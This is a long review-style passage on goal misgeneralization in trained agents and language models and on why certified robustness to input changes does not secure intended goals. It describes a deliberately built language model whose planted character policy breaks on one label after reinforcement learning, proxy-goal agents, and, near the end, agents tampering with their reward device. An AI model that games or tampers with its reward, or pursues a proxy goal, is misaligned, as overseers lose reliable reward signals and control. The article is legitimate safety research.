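A lead of 200 points, for example, means the agent should choose A about 76% of the time. Such scores cannot describe an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds, and diamonds to crosses. If many agents had circular preferences like this, scores fitted to some pairs would predict the others badly. Brown and Young fitted scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the preferred object in the rest. Excluding near-ties, the predictions were correct for 89.7% of the held-out pairs, compared with about 50% for guessing. This figure is an average over 298 agents, 190 of which had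 trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze.

Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross mainly sought crosses, for example, but one trained on a red diamond mainly sought red things. In the earlier maze experiments, an agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89% of 102 trials. So a general rule such as "networks prefer shape" would not have predicted several of these results.

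Goals from the first stage of training also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred diamonds and blue objects. Across all two-stage agents, features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher than they did in comparable agents that had never trained on them.

If the two goals had a feature in common, the first stage also affected what the agent learned in the second. Agents that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but they valued crosses much less than agents trained on a red cross alone. Brown and Young explain this with a simple model of training. An object's score is the sum of the values of its features. Training raises the score of the current goal to a fixed target and then stops. In a simplified version, the target is 1 and the features share each increase equally:

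| After training on | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| A red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A red diamond, then a red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, the red cross already scores 0.5 because it is red. It needs only another 0.5, and half of that is added to the value of red. The value of diamonds doesn't change because no diamond appears in the second stage. An old goal can therefore persist through further training in which it doesn't affect the reward.

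The full model also accounts for some features being easier to learn than others and for training on one feature affecting the value of another. Using only an agent's training history, it predicted the direction of preference in about 88% of pairs, compared with 77% for a version given only the last stage. On another measure, which excludes episodes where the agent reached neither object, the figures were 79% and 72%. A version given both stages but not their order did almost as well as the full model.

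The agents developed these preferences during ordinary training, in which the reward never concerned a choice between two objects. But not all of the preferences are mistakes, because the object an agent last trained on appears in only 23 of the 276 pairs, and the other 253 have no correct choice. The study is therefore better evidence about which goals carry over than about how often agents go wrong. It also used only one type of network, one training method, one kind of maze and one training run for each agent.

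### A failure built into a language model

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, instead built the failure into a model. They started with Gemma 3 1B Instruct, a small language model, and a set of multiple-choice questions. Each question was labeled either "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", and the same questions appeared under both labels.

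1. The researchers wrote sample replies for two characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. Each reply begins with the character's name.
2. They trained the model to imitate these replies, using 1,500 of them. Afterwards it replied as Alice about half of the time and as Bob the other half.
3. They applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only. The model earned reward for correct answers, and the name it used did not affect the reward.

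The model soon replied as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, and its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 0.40 to 0. When the researchers trained it on label B instead, it replied as Bob, and its accuracy on questions labelled A fell to 0.

The model had not lost the knowledge that the questions required. Before the experiment it answered 65% of them correctly, about the same as after training on label A. Barzdukas and colleagues noticed that accuracy should have roughly doubled when the share of replies from Alice doubled. They attribute the smaller rise to always taking the model's most probable output. In preliminary runs with random sampling, accuracy rose from 30% to 60%.

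They describe the model as a mixture of fixed policies, where a policy is a rule for responding to prompts. Policy *i* has a share wᵢ of the mixture, which depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ. In an idealized version of the training, that number changes at the rate:

> wᵢ × (rᵢ − r̄)

Here rᵢ is the policy's average reward on the training questions, and r̄ is the average for the whole mixture. Suppose Alice answers 60% of questions labelled A correctly, Bob refuses them all, and each makes up half of the mixture. Then r̄ is 0.3, so Alice's number rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. The calculation doesn't include what either of them does with questions labelled B.

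The same equation covers an intended policy and a proxy policy that earn equal reward. If both earn more reward than the rest of the mixture, both gain share, but the one that starts with the larger share gains faster. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the ratio of the larger share to the smaller keeps growing, so training magnifies the initial advantage even though the two policies earn the same reward.

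A model that refuses to answer is hardly pursuing another goal competently, so refusal is a weak example of goal misgeneralization. A second version of the experiment is closer to the definition because each character gives the letter after the correct one instead of refusing, which requires working out the correct answer first. Training on label A raised accuracy on that label from 40% to 65% and lowered accuracy on label B from 40% to 15%. The effect also appeared in a much larger model, with 27 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 92% on one label and fell from 44% to 0% on the other.

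Another version concerned developers who regularly train a model on recent tasks to keep it reliable. Each question was labeled with a year from 2024 to 2027, and each of three policies answered questions up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. Training on 2025 questions and then on 2026 questions improved accuracy for each of those years in turn, but accuracy for 2027 necessarily stayed at zero because none of the three policies answered questions from that year.

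In every version, the researchers planted the bad behaviour during the imitation stage, and reinforcement learning only selected among the policies already present. Barzdukas and colleagues offer their examples as proof that success in training can come with worse behaviour elsewhere, even when the model has the necessary ability. They do not expect natural failures to look much like these examples, and the experiments do not show how often ordinary training leads to such failures.

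The labelled prompts differ by a single letter, so testing the first model with small edits could reveal its failure. Barzdukas and colleagues also ran a version without labels, in which one character answers science questions and the other answers questions about a reading passage. Training on the reading questions doubled accuracy on them, from 17% to 34%, and reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37% to 0%. Changing a few words doesn't turn one kind of question into the other, so a test of small edits would probably miss the same failure in that model.

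## Why does robustness to input changes not secure the goal?

Suppose that engineers take the CoinRun agent that learned to go right instead of getting the coin, and certify that no change with a Euclidean length below 0.64 alters its action at any image it saw in training. This radius comes from the earlier worked example of randomized smoothing. Assuming that it holds at every image is generous, since a real agent's certified radius varies from one state to the next. The agent still runs past the coin when someone moves it.

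The certificates do not secure the intended goal, for three reasons. They cover only some inputs, an unchanged action is not necessarily a correct one, and the goal takes many steps to achieve, while the certificates apply to single actions.

### The moved coin is outside the bound

Let the coin fill a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values between 0 and 1, and each value differs from the background by 0.5. Moving the coin changes 192 values where it used to be and 192 where it is now. The distance between the two images is then:

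> √(384 × 0.5²) = √96 ≈ 9.8

That is about 15 times the certified radius. Adding a coin to an image without one gives a distance of 6.9. Even moving a single-pixel coin gives a distance of 1.2, which is still outside the radius. Moving the full-sized coin would stay within the radius only if the coin differed from the background by less than 0.033 per value, or about 8 of the 255 grey levels.

Researchers have certified radii larger than 0.64. For example, *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training and reported ImageNet results up to a radius of 3.5, which is still only about a third of the distance.

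But a larger radius would not solve the problem. Suppose a new method certified a radius of 10, so that the moved coin fell within the bound. In one training image, the coin is to the agent's right and the agent steps right. If the coin were moved to the agent's left, the certificate would prove that the agent still steps right, and therefore that it ignores the coin.

An agent that pursues the coin cannot have such a certificate, because it has to step right in one image and left in the other. If both actions had certificates with a radius above 4.9, half the distance between the images, the agent would have to take both actions in the image halfway between them. The intended goal therefore limits the certified radius, while an agent that always steps right has no such limit.

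CoinRun levels also contain enemies that an agent must avoid regardless of the goal it has learned. An enemy the size of the coin can appear with an input change of at most 6.9, so an agent with a robustness radius of 10 would have to ignore such enemies too. Any radius large enough to include the moved coin would prevent the agent from reacting to objects of that size.

### An unchanged action can be the wrong one

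For a single action, Wu and colleagues certify that π(s + δ) = π(s), where s is what the agent observes, δ is any change within the bound, and π is the agent's rule for picking an action. A test of correctness would compare π(s + δ) with the action that the developers want, not with π(s).

Even a classifier can be too stable under input changes. An ordinary adversarial example changes the model's answer but not the right answer. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues studied the opposite failure, which they call excessive invariance, where the model keeps its answer even though a small change has altered the right one. In one case, changing 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, and models that were too stable still labelled it 3.

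To produce such images automatically, the researchers searched the training images of other digits for the closest match to the original after small rotations and shifts. They then used that match to alter the original within a set bound. One of them also edited digits by hand. People then labelled the results, and a change counted as successful if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the automatic method succeeded on 37% of images and hand editing on 88%.

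One of the models Tramèr and colleagues tested had a certificate for exactly this bound, a proof that the model gives at least 87% of test digits their original label even if an attacker changes each pixel by up to 0.4. On the automatically altered images, the model kept the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it agreed with people 12% of the time. Tramèr and colleagues found no fault in the proof, but it treats the original label as correct for every image within the bound, and people no longer thought that label was correct for many of these images.

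Training for stability made the problem worse. On the successful images with a bound of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained for that bound never did. Training against larger changes reduced agreement more, and even training against changes below 0.1 reduced it somewhat.

All of these measurements come from handwritten digits, the only images on which models were then robust to such large changes. Tramèr and colleagues expect the same trade-off in photographs once models become comparably robust there. Replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple in one ImageNet photograph changed the image by a distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier that is stable at that distance will give the pineapple the same label as the goldfinch, while one that is not may change its label because of the noise.

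Their explanation of how training produces such a classifier closely resembles the story of the coin. In a simplified version of their model, two features of the input matter:

- The first feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign determines the right label.
- The second feature is +1 or −1. Among all possible inputs, its sign matches the label only 50.5% of the time, hardly better than chance. In the tidied-up dataset that developers train on, it matches 99% of the time.

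Suppose an attacker can move each feature by 0.99. The first feature becomes useless, because 0.5 − 0.99 is negative. The second keeps its sign, because 1 − 0.99 is positive. A classifier that relies on the second feature is 99% accurate under attack, so training for robustness at this bound favours it over a classifier that relies on the feature that matters. Something similar could happen in CoinRun. The tall wall at the end of a level presumably fills more of the screen than the coin does, so an attacker would need a larger change to hide it, and a proxy goal tied to the wall would survive attacks that defeat a goal tied to the coin.

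A better measure of distance would avoid the trade-off if it always placed inputs that need the same answer closer together than inputs that need different answers. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as solving the task itself, because it would let anyone label a new input by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. For the CoinRun agent, a bound containing only images in which stepping right is correct would have to encode the intended goal.

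### A goal takes many steps

Most actions in a CoinRun level serve both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level. Jumping over an enemy, for example, helps with either. The goals call for different actions only when the coin has been moved away from the end, so robustness certificates for actions in other situations give no information about which goal the agent has learned.

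A certificate on total reward covers the whole episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021) developed one in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, partly because some actions matter much more than others. In Pong, for instance, the paddle's movements are crucial when the ball is close and almost irrelevant when it is moving away. Their method adds random noise to each observation and guarantees a minimum expected reward, even if some actions change.

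The proof for image classifiers does not directly apply to agents, because an attacker can watch how an agent responds to earlier noise and adjust the next change accordingly. Kumar and colleagues proved a version that accounts for such an attacker. In Pong and a pole-balancing task, their defended agents had a guaranteed average score higher than the average undefended agents achieved under an actual attack.

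This guarantee is much closer to what developers care about, but it still leaves the coin where it was. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, the total reward under attack is:

> J = sum over steps t of [ γᵗ × R(sₜ, π(sₜ + δₜ)) ]

- sₜ is the true state of the game at step t.
- δₜ is the attacker's change to what the agent observes.
- R is the reward for taking an action in a state.
- γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight.

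The change δₜ appears only inside π, so the attacker affects what the agent sees and, through that, what it does. Suppose an attacker edits the picture so that the coin appears in the middle of the level. The real coin is still at the end, and an agent that goes right collects it. If the developers instead move the real coin to the middle, the agent may receive the same picture, but running to the end is now a mistake. A certificate computed in the training levels covers only the case where the attacker edits the picture. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also considers attackers who interfere with the agent's actions, but those attackers do not move the coin either.

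An agent can also reach a distinguishing situation through its own actions. In another experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization*, an agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left standing. While the agent was still clumsy, there were usually ten trees, and getting better at chopping always increased its reward. Once it became skilled, it cut down every tree in most copies of its environment and then earned almost nothing for a long time, until it learned to stop chopping when few trees remained. When the researchers set the regrowth rate to zero for an empty plot, the trees died out permanently. The damage came from repeating an action that had always earned a reward before, without anyone tampering with the agent's observations.

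### The right goal with fragile vision

The converse case is an agent that goes for the coin wherever the developers put it but whose vision is as fragile as that of the network that misread the panda. An attacker who changes each colour value by 0.007 might make it mistake an enemy for empty ground. Its goal has carried over, and it has no input robustness. Combining the two goals with stable or fragile vision gives four possible agents:

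| Goal learned | Vision | Pixels altered, coin at the end | Pixels unaltered, coin moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Stable | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Get the coin | Fragile | May fail | Gets the coin |
| Go right | Stable | Gets the coin | Usually runs past it |
| Go right | Fragile | May fail | Usually runs past it |

Altering pixels in the training levels tests whether an agent's vision is stable, but both agents with stable vision pass that test, and only moving the coin distinguishes them. The table shows that neither property implies the other. How often each combination occurs in practice, and whether training for one property tends to produce the other, are empirical questions.

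### Is the misread panda also a failure of the goal?

The table treats goals and competence as separate, but a commenter on *2-D Robustness* questioned that separation in the panda example. If answering "gibbon" is a failure of the network's objective, then robustness to such input changes would be evidence about its goals.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* concedes that the two kinds of failure are hard to separate in models trained on labelled examples, and cites the debate over whether adversarial examples are "bugs or features". They count as features if the network relies on faint patterns that actually help predict the labels.

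The paper argues that capabilities and goals are easier to separate in agents than in classifiers. An agent's capabilities roughly correspond to its grasp of how the environment works, and its goal corresponds to the reward function. A classifier gives one answer per image and never has to find a way around an obstacle, so its behaviour shows little skill apart from the answer itself.

The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* does not clearly exclude the panda either. If brief further training would make the network label the altered image correctly, the network counts as capable of the task. One could then describe it as pursuing a different goal, that of following whatever faint patterns matched the labels in training. The paper's examples are meant to involve a non-trivial task that the model performs almost as well as possible, and it is debatable whether following faint patterns qualifies.

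Language models present similar borderline cases. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, reports a researcher's view that when models trained to predict text produce falsehoods, it is a matter of judgement whether this reflects a flaw in the objective or a lack of ability.

Even if the objection is right and the panda error is a failure of the goal, a certificate with a radius of 0.64 rules out only failures caused by changes up to that size. Moving the coin changes the input by 9.8, so the certificate does not cover it. The argument from the three gaps does not depend on where competence ends and goals begin, because it relies on the size of the bound, the answer taken as correct and the attacker's inability to move the coin.

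### Can behaviour reveal a goal at all?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, raise a more general difficulty. They write about inferring what people want, but their model applies to any agent. In it, a planner turns a reward function into actions. They prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it receives.

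The CoinRun agent's behaviour could therefore come from a competent planner with the goal of going right. It could also come from a planner whose goal is to get the coin but which always looks for it at the end of the level, or from one whose goal is to avoid the coin but which plans badly. Watching the agent in more levels cannot show which explanation is correct, because we can adjust the assumed planner to fit whatever the agent does.

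Preferring the simplest explanation does not help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, several useless explanations are among the simplest:

- The reward is always zero, and the planner ignores it and produces the observed behaviour.
- The reward is 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
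- The reward is −1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for anything else, and the planner always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Reversing both the reward function and the planner also gives an explanation about as simple as the original, so simplicity cannot distinguish an agent that wants coins from one that wants to avoid them and plans backwards. These results assume a reasonable choice of programming language, since simplicity depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue for the conjecture that a sensible account of human behaviour is more complex than the useless ones.

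They conclude that observers need assumptions about what approximately rational behaviour looks like and cannot get these from observation alone, but they do not conclude that goals are unknowable. People evidently share many such assumptions, because they often agree about what someone else wanted and where that person went wrong.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* makes assumptions of this kind explicit. Its test for goal-directed behaviour requires a prior over possible goals and a model of how an agent with a given goal behaves. In a common choice of model, the probability that an agent takes a path increases exponentially with the path's reward. The proposal beneath *2-D Robustness* for measuring capability separately needs a similar assumption, because it starts by inferring a reward function from behaviour.

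Experimenters can also intervene to test whether a system lacks the skills for a task. Suppose they train the CoinRun agent further on levels with displaced coins. If it starts to collect them after far less training than a new agent would need, it probably had the necessary skills already and had been using them for something else. If it needs as much training as a new agent, it probably lacked those skills. With a language model, changing the prompt can serve the same purpose. If one more worked example, with no unknown values, stopped Gopher from outputting "What's 6?", that would suggest the model could do the task all along. Neither test is conclusive, because further training or another example may teach a new skill as well as reveal an old one.

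Some systems are designed to keep the goal separate from the competence. For example, a robot may plan its movements by searching for those that score well on a reward function written by engineers. If it chooses a poor plan, the engineers can check whether the function gives a better plan a higher score. If so, the search failed and the goal is intact. A single network trained to turn pixels directly into actions has no such function to check.

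The distinction therefore still holds for agents that act over many steps, but as a practical judgement that depends on stated assumptions and can change after further tests. Individual cases may remain disputed. Hadshar found in 2023 that examples of goal misgeneralization were "sparse, open to interpretation". Brown and Young's 108 maze agents have since added a good deal of evidence, but most of the choices those agents faced had no correct answer. The distinction is much weaker for a classifier that gives one answer per image, and calling the misclassification of the panda a failure of competence is partly a choice of words.

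## Does resistance to perturbations carry over to new images and to human categories?

Input robustness does not imply goal generalization, but training for robustness might still tend to produce other useful properties. Researchers have looked for such side benefits mostly in image classifiers, where input robustness is easiest to measure. The RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by accuracy under a standard set of attacks, and anyone can download many of the networks and test them in other ways. Most of these tests check whether robust networks do better on new kinds of photographs or sort images into categories more the way people do.

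### Changes that people can see too

An adversarial change to an ordinary network's input usually looks like faint noise or is invisible. Images optimized to control an adversarially trained network's responses, by contrast, have had matching effects on human behaviour and on activity in the visual cortex of other primates. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments that found this. One recent comparison found that adversarially trained networks gave researchers stronger control over neurons than ordinary networks did.

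They also describe a 2020 experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs. It used images that an ordinary network and a robust one classified differently, and people tended to agree with the robust network. When both networks were robust, people often could not recognize anything in the images.

Greater tolerance of changes to an image can also come with less resemblance to human vision. In *Beyond Adversarial Robustness*, Feng, Linsley and colleagues measured the smallest change that altered each network's answer, and how much that change overlapped with the pixels people rely on. Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet tolerated larger changes, but the changes that fooled them overlapped less with those pixels. Adversarial training improved both measures but somewhat reduced accuracy. Harmonization, a method that earlier work had reported to bring networks closer to human vision,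 improved both without reducing accuracy.

### How many images count as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, argue for a much tighter connection, in which no network can become fully robust until its categories are about as narrow as human ones. For each category, they consider the set of all images that a network assigns to it with more than 90% confidence. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. If the "cat" set extends in nearly all of these directions, it passes close to every other image, and a small change to an image of a dog can make the network classify it as a cat.

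To measure such a set, they started from random noise, adjusted it until the network was confident, and repeated this many times. They then calculated the effective number of dimensions in which the resulting images vary:

> d = (sum of λⱼ)² / (sum of λⱼ²)

Here λⱼ is the variance of the images along direction j. If the images vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10. If they vary in only two directions, with variances of 1 and 0.1, d is about 1.2 because the second direction adds little.

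Photographs of a single category had a d of about 10, while an ordinary network's categories had a d of about 3,060. Salvatore and colleagues found a similar gap in CLIP, a model that matches images to text. In its space of 150,528 dimensions, the images it matched strongly to "a photo of a bedroom" had a d above 135,000, and so did the images it matched to a meaningless string of letters.

A simplified model shows why this would make a network fragile. For a random image and a randomly placed category set, each direction in which the set does not extend adds one sixth, on average, to the squared distance between them. For images of 3,072 values, the squared distance is about 500 when the set has few dimensions and about 50 when it has all of them.

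Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had categories that had fewer dimensions and lay further from random images. The most robust networks still had a d of about 250. For one network with 71% accuracy under attack, people could recognize the images generated for "horse", "dog" and "deer", and these categories had a d between 80 and 140. A network with 43% accuracy under attack produced only images that looked like noise.

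If this argument is right, completely solving adversarial examples would also give networks at least part of human perception. However, the sampling method may explain some of the correlation. The search starts from noise and stops as soon as the network is confident. An easily fooled network becomes confident after a tiny change, so its samples are still almost pure noise and vary in almost every direction. A robust network requires larger changes, which leave less of the noise.

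The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figure for people comes from ordinary photographs. People still recognize a cat in a noisy photograph, and noise can vary in all 3,072 directions, so the set of images that people would call a cat is larger than the set of cat photographs. Matching the number of dimensions would not be enough anyway, since two categories with the same number can contain quite different images.

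### New photographs of familiar objects

The largest early study of whether robustness to artificial changes carries over to natural ones found little connection. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Some conditions used altered images, and others used unaltered photographs collected differently from the originals.

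Networks that do well on the standard test usually do well on new photographs too, whether or not anyone trained them to be robust. To separate the two effects, Taori and colleagues fitted a line to the results of the standard networks and measured how far each network rose above it:

> effective robustness = accuracy on the new photographs − accuracy predicted from the standard test

For example, a network that reaches 67% on the new photographs when the line predicts 65% has an effective robustness of 2 points. On ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs meant to reproduce the original test, the correlation between effective robustness and robustness to attacks was −0.05. The correlation with robustness to noise, blur, simulated weather and similar corruptions was 0.24.

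There were exceptions. In one test, the classifier had to label neighbouring frames of a video, which look almost identical to people, and was scored on the frame it handled worst. Adversarially trained networks scored above the line by an average of 6.7 points on one video collection and 4.9 on another. But they were less accurate to begin with, and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, a common network design, still scored 8.5 points lower than the ordinary version on the first collection and 0.7 points lower on the second.

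Another exception, on ImageNet-R, is harder to attribute to small changes because the dataset contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained network with an added denoising step beat the line there by 22.7 points and its ordinary counterpart by 5.7. Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped under several natural shifts, but not reliably. One network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

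Researchers have since tried to explain when adversarial training helps and when it harms. Much of this work concerns spurious features, which predict the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem, most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land, so a classifier can score well in training by using the background.

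Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, showed that adversarial training can make a simple linear model rely more on spurious features. This happened whenever the attack had a limit on the total size of its change to the input. When the limit applied to each input value separately, it happened only if the spurious feature had a larger scale than the feature that mattered. The reason is similar to the one in the earlier two-feature example from Tramèr and colleagues, where the misleading feature was the one large enough to survive the attack.

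Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which the effect reverses. They trained one classifier on clean data, used it to compute adversarial changes, and trained a second classifier on the altered data. When the change to each input value was limited separately, the second classifier relied less on the spurious feature if that feature was only moderately correlated with the label, or if the correlation was very strong but the feature that mattered was easier to learn. Their analysis covers linear classifiers and was tested on synthetic data, so it shows that the effect can reverse but not how often it does. Outside image recognition, *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) also reports a gain and cites earlier studies with similar results.

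Even on ordinary ImageNet photographs, adversarial training corrects some errors and introduces others. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained against changes of increasing Euclidean length:

| Changes used in training | Accuracy | Errors corrected | New errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | – | – |
| Up to 0.5 | 73.2% | 4.6% | 7.6% |
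| Up to 1.0 | 70.4% | 4.3% | 10.0% |
| Up to 3.0 | 62.8% | 3.6% | 16.9% |

The last two columns give shares of all 50,000 test photographs. Some of the differences may not come from adversarial training, since any two separately trained networks disagree on some images. But Zhang and colleagues show that fine detail misled the ordinary network on many of the photographs that only the robust one got right. The ordinary network classified 31.8% of these correctly once they filtered out the finest detail. Trimming 2% from the edges of the photographs removed about a third of this group but added about as many others, so these failures became no rarer.

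Methods other than adversarial training can also improve performance under distribution shift. One is to use a generative classifier, which learns what images of each category look like, whereas an ordinary classifier learns only to tell the categories apart. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025), generative classifiers did better than ordinary ones under distribution shift on all five datasets tested. On some of these, they also did better than expected from their accuracy without the shift.

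### Where robust networks and people part ways

Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which robust networks disagree, and then asked people what the images showed. They used four ImageNet classifiers, all adversarially trained to resist changes of up to 4 of the 255 grey levels per colour value. The experiment had four steps:

1. Choose two of the networks and two categories, such as "lion" and "race car", and assign one category to each network.
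2. Search the inputs of an image generator for an image that makes each network confident in its assigned category. The search minimizes −log P₁(lion) − log P₂(race car), where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If both are 0.9, the total is about 0.2. If either is 0.01, it is at least 4.6.
3. Repeat this for all six pairs of networks and all 56 ordered pairs of eight categories, and keep three images for each combination. This gave 1,008 images.
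4. Show the images to 60 people, who choose between the two categories and say how certain they are. Ten people judged each image.

Each of the four networks agreed with individual people 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with that network. The majority judgement of the other nine people matched an individual's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on images where all ten people agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

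These figures look worse for the networks than they are, because the average over the four has to be 50% however people answer. The two networks behind each image choose opposite categories, so every human answer agrees with exactly one of them. A single network could still score well above 50%. In simulations where people's choices followed one network's preferences, that network reached 85.5% to 87.9%, which would leave the other three averaging about 38%. The experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others. A finer comparison, which took account of how confident the networks and the people were, found a weak match with people for two of the four.

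The stronger evidence comes from 17 other adversarially trained networks. They were not used to make the images, so the design did not hold their scores near 50%. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, and the best of them reached 73.2%, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Because the images came from disagreements between similar networks, they are probably harder than typical photographs, so 67.3% is not an estimate of how often robust networks agree with people in ordinary use.

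Among the 17 networks, those that were more accurate under attack did not agree more closely with people. But this comparison included no ordinary networks, so it cannot show whether adversarial training had brought all 17 somewhat closer to people. Reznik and colleagues accept the earlier evidence that it does. They attribute the remaining gap to adversarial training constraining a network's answers only close to the training photographs, with no direct guidance on where category boundaries should lie further away.

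### Which kinds of resemblance go with robustness

In *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Hoak, Li and McDaniel compared robust and ordinary networks on a much larger scale, scoring 144 networks on 105 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's internal activity with recordings from the visual cortex, some compare its errors with people's, and some measure its accuracy on difficult images. They then attacked the networks with changes of a quarter, a half and one grey level per colour value.

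Average resemblance to human or animal vision predicted robustness poorly. Under the weakest attack, networks' average scores on brain recordings accounted for 9% of the variation in accuracy between them, and their average scores on human behaviour for 6%. Under the strongest attack, these figures fell to 3% and almost zero. Earlier studies reported that networks with a first stage modelled on the visual cortex were more robust. Hoak and colleagues had to exclude seven such networks because the attacks could not run properly on them, and they suspect that the earlier studies overstated the robustness of these networks for the same reason.

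Individual benchmarks were more informative. Robust networks responded to texture more like an early visual area of the brain. They were also more likely to classify by shape when an image combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On benchmarks of human behaviour, by contrast, higher scores often went with lower robustness under the stronger attacks. With 105 benchmarks, some will correlate with robustness by chance, but several benchmarks supported the results on texture and shape.

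When Hoak and colleagues plotted the networks by their scores on all the benchmarks, the robust ones formed a tight cluster, while many of the others were scattered. They take this as a sign that robustness depends on specific human-like properties. The robust networks could also cluster because they were trained in similar ways, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Categories without goals

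These studies often use "alignment" to mean resemblance to human vision, which concerns how a network classifies images, not what a system tries to bring about. A classifier has no goals, and the nearest thing it has to a proxy goal is a spurious feature, such as the water behind a water bird. Adversarial training can increase or reduce reliance on such features, so even this analogy gives no general reason to expect adversarial training to favour the intended goal.

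Human-like categories could help the CoinRun agent recognize the coin, but neither they nor stable vision would determine whether the agent goes for the coin or for the end of the level.

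## How does work on perturbations come to be cited as progress on alignment?

Researchers who study small input changes sometimes present their results as a contribution to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. One machine learning researcher recalls whole rooms of conference posters on variations of bounded attacks. Nearly all of them claimed to help AI safety, alignment, robustness or generalization, and in the researcher's view nearly all of those claims were wrong. This is one person's testimony, not a count of posters. The researcher also objects that adversarial training mainly makes models more capable, because it removes errors developers already know how to find and leaves those nobody can see, but still thinks it has some place among many other methods.

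Some published claims rest on little more than a shared word or a resemblance between two problems, while stronger ones describe how a fragile network could affect what another system learns.

### From a result to a claim about alignment

Salvatore and colleagues, who measured how many dimensions a network's image categories have, call adversarial examples "a prototypical warmup problem of misalignment at the level of perception". They found that networks confidently assign far more images to a category than people would, a mismatch they describe as misalignment. They point out that aligning a system with human values also requires good behaviour across an enormous number of possible inputs, and they hope that ideas for solving adversarial examples "may then transfer to solving more general problems of alignment".

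Their experiments support only the first step. Most problems in machine learning, including spam filtering, have a vast number of possible inputs, so this similarity gives little reason to expect that a solution to one will solve another. Salvatore and colleagues themselves warn that alignment may be even harder than adversarial examples, which researchers have failed to solve in over a decade.

An essay called *The Hammer and the Nuke* makes a more specific claim, which concerns certificates. Its subject is reward tampering. A physical device computes an agent's reward, so a sufficiently capable agent might raise its reward by interfering with the device instead of doing the task. The reward that the agent observes is then:

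> R(s, a) + ν

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s of the task, and ν is whatever the tampering adds. In research on corrupted rewards, an outside attacker chooses ν to make the agent do as badly as possible, whereas an agent that tampers chooses ν to maximize its own score. The essay concludes that ordinary worst-case robustness doesn't prevent tampering, because it only limits how badly the agent does under a hostile ν.

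The essay proposes invariance as the remedy, meaning that the agent takes the same actions whatever state the reward device is in. Tampering would then not change the agent's behaviour, so the agent would supposedly have no reason to tamper. Randomized smoothing and related methods can prove that a network's output stays the same under certain changes, so the essay counts them as "structural progress toward alignment".

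This argument doesn't rule out an agent that meets the essay's definition of invariance and still tampers in every episode. Such an agent could go straight to the device and set the reward to its maximum whatever the device currently shows, so its actions wouldn't depend on the device's state. Another problem is that smoothing covers small changes to an input, and setting a reward to its maximum may be a large one.

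The claim would be limited even without this gap. The essay acknowledges that an agent that never tampers still optimizes the reward it was given, and that the difference between this reward and what people want is "untouched". It also acknowledges that nobody has a reliable way to specify which parts of the physical world count as the reward device.

### Definitions that assume the goal

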